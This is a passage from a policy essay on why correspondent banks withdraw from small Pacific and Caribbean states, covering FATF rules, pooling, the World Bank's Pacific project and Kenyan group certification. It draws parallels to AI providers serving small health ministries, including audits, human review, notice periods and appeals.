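In October 2024 FATF changed how it chooses countries for active review, the stage that can end in a listing. A country with a bad assessment now has priority if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector has assets above $10 billion. FATF does not give priority to countries the United Nations calls least developed, unless it agrees that one poses a significant risk. Even then, the country may get two years to work on its problems. FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the next round of assessments.

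The effect will differ among small jurisdictions. Tuvalu and Kiribati are least developed countries, so FATF will normally not prioritise them, and Tonga meets none of the three conditions for priority. Bermuda, Jersey and Barbados are high-income, so they remain high priorities. This does not address Mottley's complaint, but a financial centre can move far more dirty money than an atoll state can.

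When a country stays off the list, correspondents may estimate a lower chance of a penalty (p) for serving its banks and do fewer checks (C) on them. The revenue (R) they earn from those banks does not change, so they would still want to drop the smallest ones.

In February 2025 FATF changed its standards. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must take account of what a bank has already done to reduce its risks, so that a partial understanding of those risks does not lead banks to overcomply. FATF had given similar reassurance in 2014 and 2015, but only as advice. Reviewers grade countries against the standards, so a supervisor that frightens banks into excessive checks could now, at least in theory, lower its own country's grades.

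The fruit picker in Queensland might benefit, because an Australian bank could ask the Brisbane firm fewer questions about transfers of A$390, which AUSTRAC already considered low-risk. The account between the Australian bank and the Tongan bank is harder to simplify, because a separate FATF recommendation requires extra checks on foreign respondent banks, and American correspondents still have to satisfy section 312.

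The study of the Pacific's banking links suggested going further and exploring "safe harbour" frameworks for payments to the region. A safe harbour protects a firm from punishment if it has carried out specified checks and something still goes wrong. Suppose an AI supplier put the yearly chance of a $50 million penalty over the ministry at one in 1,000, and so expected to lose $35,200 a year on the account. If the law accepted an identity check and a $5,000 remote test as sufficient, and the chance of a penalty fell back to one in 100,000, the supplier would expect to make $9,300 a year and would keep the ministry as a customer.

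The checks would have to depend on how the model is used, not on the country. A ministry that used it only to write leaflets about diabetes might need nothing beyond the identity check, while the triage assistant would need the test.

### One file for several suppliers

A respondent bank answers much the same questions for each correspondent. SWIFT has run a registry since 2014 where a bank can file its documents once for all its correspondents to read. Pacific countries started work on shared electronic platforms for checking the banks' own customers, but these did not materialise, partly because the countries could not harmonise their legal and data protection standards, according to the World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024).

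Even researchers had trouble getting information from the Pacific. When the World Bank surveyed countries there for its 2023 study, it received three responses, none with specific data on correspondent relationships.

A shared file would also save less than it seems to, because the correspondent would still have to judge the documents and would be liable if it judged wrongly. Suppose half of the $80,000 it spends on the small respondent in the earlier banking example goes on collecting documents. If a registry removed that half, the correspondent would still lose $50,000 a year.

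AI suppliers could gain more, because a single audit might serve several of them. If the ministry's model provider, cloud platform and insurer split the $40,000 audit equally, the model provider's share would be about $13,300, and it would make just under $1,000 a year on the account. The law would have to let each supplier rely on an audit that it did not commission alone. The three would also have to agree on what to audit, though the insurer wants to know whether nurses read the grades and the platform mostly wants to know who the customer is. The audit file would need good protection, since a list of a hospital's weaknesses is useful to an attacker.

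### Pooling small customers

The World Bank concluded from its 2023 study that correspondent banks left the Pacific more because the business was too small than because compliance was poor. In its project document, the Bank describes better compliance as necessary but not sufficient. Pooling addresses the size problem directly by putting several small customers behind one intermediary.

Suppose five banks like the small respondent each bring in $40,000, and the correspondent would spend $80,000 checking each one separately. If the banks connect through a single intermediary, the correspondent spends $100,000 checking the intermediary, a little more than it would spend on an ordinary respondent because there is more to check.

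| | Five separate accounts | One pooled account, risk controlled | One pooled account, risk unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (R) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Due diligence (C) | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected penalty (pL) | $250,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected result | −$450,000 | +$50,000 | −$150,000 |

The pooled account is worth keeping in the middle column but not in the last. With a penalty of $50 million, the correspondent breaks even when the yearly chance of a penalty is 0.2 per cent. Five banks with a 0.1 per cent chance each would together bring about 0.5 per cent, so the intermediary has to cut the combined risk by more than half. It can do this only by supervising its members properly, as the British intermediary did in Belize.

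Supervision also costs the intermediary money. If it spent $20,000 a year on each bank, the five members would have to find $100,000 between them. Even if the correspondent gave up its whole $50,000 profit in lower fees, that would cover only half. Pooling also means that one bad bank could lose all five banks their account, so the intermediary needs the power to expel a member before the correspondent closes it.

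AI deployers could pool more easily. Suppose three ministries like the one in the triage case, each paying $30,000 a year, shared one assistant run by a regional organisation. After paying for computing, the provider would have $45,000 left. It would spend $40,000 on a single audit and perhaps $2,100 on routine checks and expected penalties, leaving a profit of $2,900. If each ministry were audited separately, the provider would lose about $77,000 a year. The regional organisation could also store the grades and test the assistant in each country. It would have to test carefully, since a program that interprets patients correctly in Samoa may misinterpret patients in Kiribati.

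### The Pacific project

The most ambitious attempt to keep small states connected is the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project. The Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main intergovernmental body, runs it with World Bank money. It is a response to the loss of about 60 per cent of the region's correspondent relationships since 2011.

The World Bank approved the project in August 2024 with $68 million in grants and credits. It came into force on 18 April 2025 and runs to 2030. The first participants were Fiji, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Samoa, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. According to the World Bank's *Solomon Islands joins regional initiative to safeguard financial lifelines* (2025), Solomon Islands joined in June 2025 with another $9 million, so later accounts give a total of $77 million.

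The project's emergency part pays a foreign financial institution to act as a stand-in correspondent when a country has lost, or is about to lose, its last correspondent in a major currency such as the US dollar. A bank that loses its correspondent usually needs six to nine months to find another, so the stand-in is supposed to assess the island banks in advance and be ready to take over quickly. Only banks that meet agreed anti-money-laundering standards can use it. The stand-in then monitors them and helps them improve their controls.

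The project therefore pays a foreign institution to supervise weak banks. Without the payment, the institution would earn more by dropping them. The payment adds to R in the exit condition and leaves the requirements unchanged.

However, the trigger is narrow. It might not have covered Belize Bank, because other banks in the country still had correspondents when Belize Bank lost its own.

Progress has been slow. Two British banks, a French bank and a firm based in Mauritius bid to be the stand-in, as Ligaiula reported from Honiara. Three of the four reached the shortlist. The Pacific Islands Forum planned to sign a contract by June 2026. According to its annual report for 2025, the project had used 0.6 per cent of its money by December, roughly $400,000, mostly on setting up its office. It had missed its targets for the year. Half of the participating countries' financial institutions were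 meant to be reporting data on their correspondents in a standard form, and none were. The index that will help decide which banks qualify for the stand-in was also unfinished.

Part of the delay was administrative. The project started late, and the Forum's staff lacked authority to approve purchases as large as the project needed until the Forum made interim arrangements.

On 25 June 2026 the Forum's secretary general, Baron Waqa, told reporters that the office was well established and that he hoped it could start on individual countries' problems (PINA's *Forum expands effort to tackle Correspondent Banking challenges across Pacific* (2026)). Days later the project's steering committee reviewed progress in Majuro, Marshall Islands (Fiji Sun's *Pacific leaders move to protect international banking links* (2026)). On 24 July a regional group that oversees the work was still discussing service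 providers (PINA (2026)). No signed contract seems to have been announced by December 2026, so the June deadline probably passed without one.

The long-term part of the project is a study of a Pacific Payments Mechanism, which would pool the region's payments. The World Bank gave the example of Tuvalu and Kiribati, whose transactions are too few to attract an international bank alone but would be "much more interesting" combined with those of Fiji, Samoa and others. The Bank expected the study to be finished in early 2026. In July officials were still arranging donors' support for it.

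Australia, Japan, New Zealand and the United States have set out principles for the mechanism's design, published with the *Co-Chairs' Summary of the 3rd Japan-Pacific Islands Finance Ministers' Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Finance. Under these principles, the mechanism should support working correspondent relationships instead of replacing them, and it should recover its costs. Recovering costs will be hard, because the project is needed precisely where payments bring in too little. If pooling the payments does not bring in enough, island customers will have to pay more or donors will have to keep contributing.

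The Cook Islands, where the losses had been heaviest, could not join on the same terms because they do not qualify for this kind of World Bank money. The same is true of Niue, Nauru, Palau and the French territories. Donors are paying into a trust fund to include them all.

A stand-in for an AI service would be easier to arrange. A regional body could keep an open-weight model on its own server, test it each year on cases from the clinics, and let a ministry switch to it if a provider withdrew. No foreign institution would have to agree during the crisis, and the ministry would already have a contingency plan, which Rwanda lacked when Babyl's parent company failed. The stand-in would have to meet the same safety requirements as the original service, or ministries might choose it to avoid them.

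### Government guarantees

Governments can also pay a supplier to stay. Early in 2025, Australia agreed to guarantee up to A$2 billion of the Pacific business of ANZ, one of its largest banks, for ten years. In return, ANZ committed to stay in nine countries in the region.

A guarantee like this protects the bank against losses on its business and can reduce the capital it has to hold. The simple exit condition leaves out the cost of that capital. Australia's guarantee does not cover fines, so the bank still has reason to fear an American prosecution. The guarantee is therefore better at keeping branches open than at persuading a bank in New York to clear dollars for Tonga.

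This protection can require a state to give up some freedom to choose its partners. Under a treaty that Australia and Nauru signed in December 2024, Australia gave Nauru money and helped to secure a bank for the island, whose only bank was leaving. In return, Nauru agreed to seek Australia's consent to certain arrangements with other countries, including in banking and telecommunications.

For AI, a donor could pay for the audits. If each audited deployer cost its provider $25,700 a year, a donor could keep fifty of them connected for about $1.3 million, far less than the Pacific banking project costs. A donor could also back a local insurer's medical policies, on condition that clinics save every grade and let nurses overrule the assistant. The ministry would then have to meet that condition to keep the donor's backing, even in a country with no AI law. But a supplier that knows a donor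 will pay has less reason to find a cheaper way of checking, and the ministry would lose its service if the donor's priorities changed.

### Vegetable growers in Kenya

Large firms have imposed standards on small suppliers abroad in food retailing as well as in banking. In the late 1990s European retailers began to write common rules for the farms that supplied them, first called EurepGAP and, since 2007, GLOBALG.A.P. The rules cover matters such as pesticide use, hygiene and record-keeping. British supermarkets had a legal motive, because a 1990 food safety law gave them a defence if they could show they had taken all reasonable precautions.

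Kenya exported green beans and other vegetables to these supermarkets, many of them grown on plots of less than a hectare. Much of the cost of compliance was fixed, since a farmer needed a secure pesticide store, washing facilities and written records whether she grew beans on half a hectare or fifty. Graffham, Karehu and MacGregor found in a 2007 study that about 60 per cent of the small growers they covered had left the certification schemes or lost their place with an exporter. Like correspondent banks, the exporters found it cheaper to deal with fewer, larger businesses.

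GLOBALG.A.P. also let growers obtain a certificate as a group. The group runs its own management system and inspects every member each year. The outside auditor checks that system and visits only a sample of farms, at least the square root of the number of members. For a group of 36 growers, that means at least six farms. Pooling through a checked intermediary in this way keeps the requirement the same for every farm while reducing the cost of proving compliance.

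The weakness of group certification in Kenya was that somebody had to run the group's office. Exporters and aid donors paid much of the cost, and some groups could not continue alone when that support ended. An AI version would need a permanent budget for clinic inspectors, since the outside auditor would rely on them for most of the evidence. The AI version's advantage over GLOBALG.A.P. is that a regional operator could take much of that evidence from stored records, such as how often nurses changed a grade, and visit only the clinics whose records suggested carelessness.

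### Notice, reasons and appeal

None of these remedies stops a supplier from misjudging a customer. A supplier that closes a clinic's account has to do only what the contract says, whereas a regulator that closes a clinic usually has to warn it, explain the decision and face a court or tribunal.

The length of notice matters most to small customers, which have few alternatives ready. In the 30 days that Anthropic's terms allow, a ministry would have to choose another model, test it on local patients and retrain its nurses. The right notice period depends on the danger. If someone were using the hospital's account to write malware, the provider should cut it off at once. If nurses had stopped reading the grades, the provider could give the ministry several months to correct this and meanwhile prevent the program from acting without a nurse.

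Requiring notice before a supplier ends service also exposes the supplier to penalties for longer. If the expected penalty is $500 a year, six more months of service would cost the supplier $250. If it is $50,000 a year, the same six months would cost $25,000, more than the supplier earns from the ministry. A law that requires long notice therefore needs to protect the supplier from penalties during that time, or the supplier will refuse such customers from the start.

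A careful customer can correct a fault if it is told the reasons for a decision against it, but correspondent banks often gave none. A model provider may have to keep its detection methods secret, but it could still name the rule it thinks the customer broke and the period when this happened. When an identity check fails, the provider could say whether the document, the register or the sanctions screening caused the problem.

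An appeal needs someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to change it. A 2019 European Union regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give business sellers reasons for adverse decisions, 30 days' notice of termination in most cases, and an internal complaints procedure. AI providers could offer the same to every organisation that uses their models in public services. Arbitration in San Francisco is not a realistic way to appeal over an account worth $30,000. A regional body could hear such cases more cheaply, but it could only recommend a result unless suppliers agreed to be bound by its decisions.

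No procedure inside the company would have helped against the order of June 2026, because the American government made the decision. Small states would need a commitment from that government, for example that any future order would exempt hospitals or give them time to change models.

### A voice in the requirements

Small jurisdictions had little part in writing the rules that their banks followed. Iceland and Luxembourg are the only FATF member countries with fewer than a million people. No Caribbean country is a member, and Australia and New Zealand are the only members from the Pacific Islands Forum. Other small jurisdictions take part through regional bodies.

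Pacific countries have had some influence through persistence. For nearly twenty years before the World Bank project began, their central banks argued for a regional answer to the loss of correspondents. In July 2024 Australia and the United States brought the region's ministers together in Brisbane with large banks, including JP Morgan, Wells Fargo and Citibank. A former adviser to the Forum called the presentation by the general manager of the National Bank of Tuvalu "a real lightbulb moment". The Australian Treasury (2024) recorded that Pacific countries had committed to exploring regional solutions, including the World Bank project. The meeting did not oblige any bank to stay.

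Pacific leaders are starting earlier on AI. In September 2026 they endorsed their first joint AI principles and agreed that these should guide a regional governance framework, to be considered in 2027. Ligaiula (2026) reports that they asked for transparency, accountability, meaningful human oversight, and protection of Pacific languages and traditional knowledge. The principles do not bind any supplier, but they give a model provider one set of requests to answer instead of a dozen. The provider could also send the Forum its draft usage policies for comment with little effort.

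### Borrowed protection and local harm

A small state that leaves the rules to suppliers gets some protection without passing a law. Anthropic's policy requires that a nurse have the power to change the grade, whatever the island's parliament has done. Where a regulator has three staff, the realistic alternative may be to have no rule for several years.

However, the supplier chooses its rules to manage its own risks, which only partly match the patients'. The overlap can still be valuable, as it was in Kenya. European retailers wanted clean beans and a legal defence, but Asfaw, Mithöfer and Waibel found that Kenyan growers who adopted the retailers' standard had fewer acute illnesses from pesticides than growers who did not. Safer spraying protected both shoppers and farmers. Only growers who could meet the standard benefited, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

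In the triage case, the provider's interests overlap with the patients' on human review, because a nurse who catches an error protects the patient and spares the provider a scandal. Their interests differ on records and on changes to the model. If the assistant misunderstands how islanders describe chest pain, few people abroad will hear of it, and the provider's liability to the ministry is capped at a year's fees. Stored grades would help an inquiry find the fault, but they could also become evidence against the provider. No supplier would lose much if its model handled a small Pacific language badly.

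Officials who rely on suppliers' rules can also get less practice in judging AI themselves. A ministry that has met every condition in its contracts may conclude that the service is safe, when it has shown only that the supplier is unlikely to suspend the service.

The state can fill part of the gap at little cost by placing duties on the deployer. It could require clinics to save every grade, report serious errors to the health authority and name an official who can stop the service. Those duties add nothing to the supplier's costs, so they give it no reason to leave. Notice before a model changes would still depend on the supplier, which may well ignore a request from a country of 90,000 people. Eight countries buying one service together would have a better chance of getting a notice requirement into the contract.
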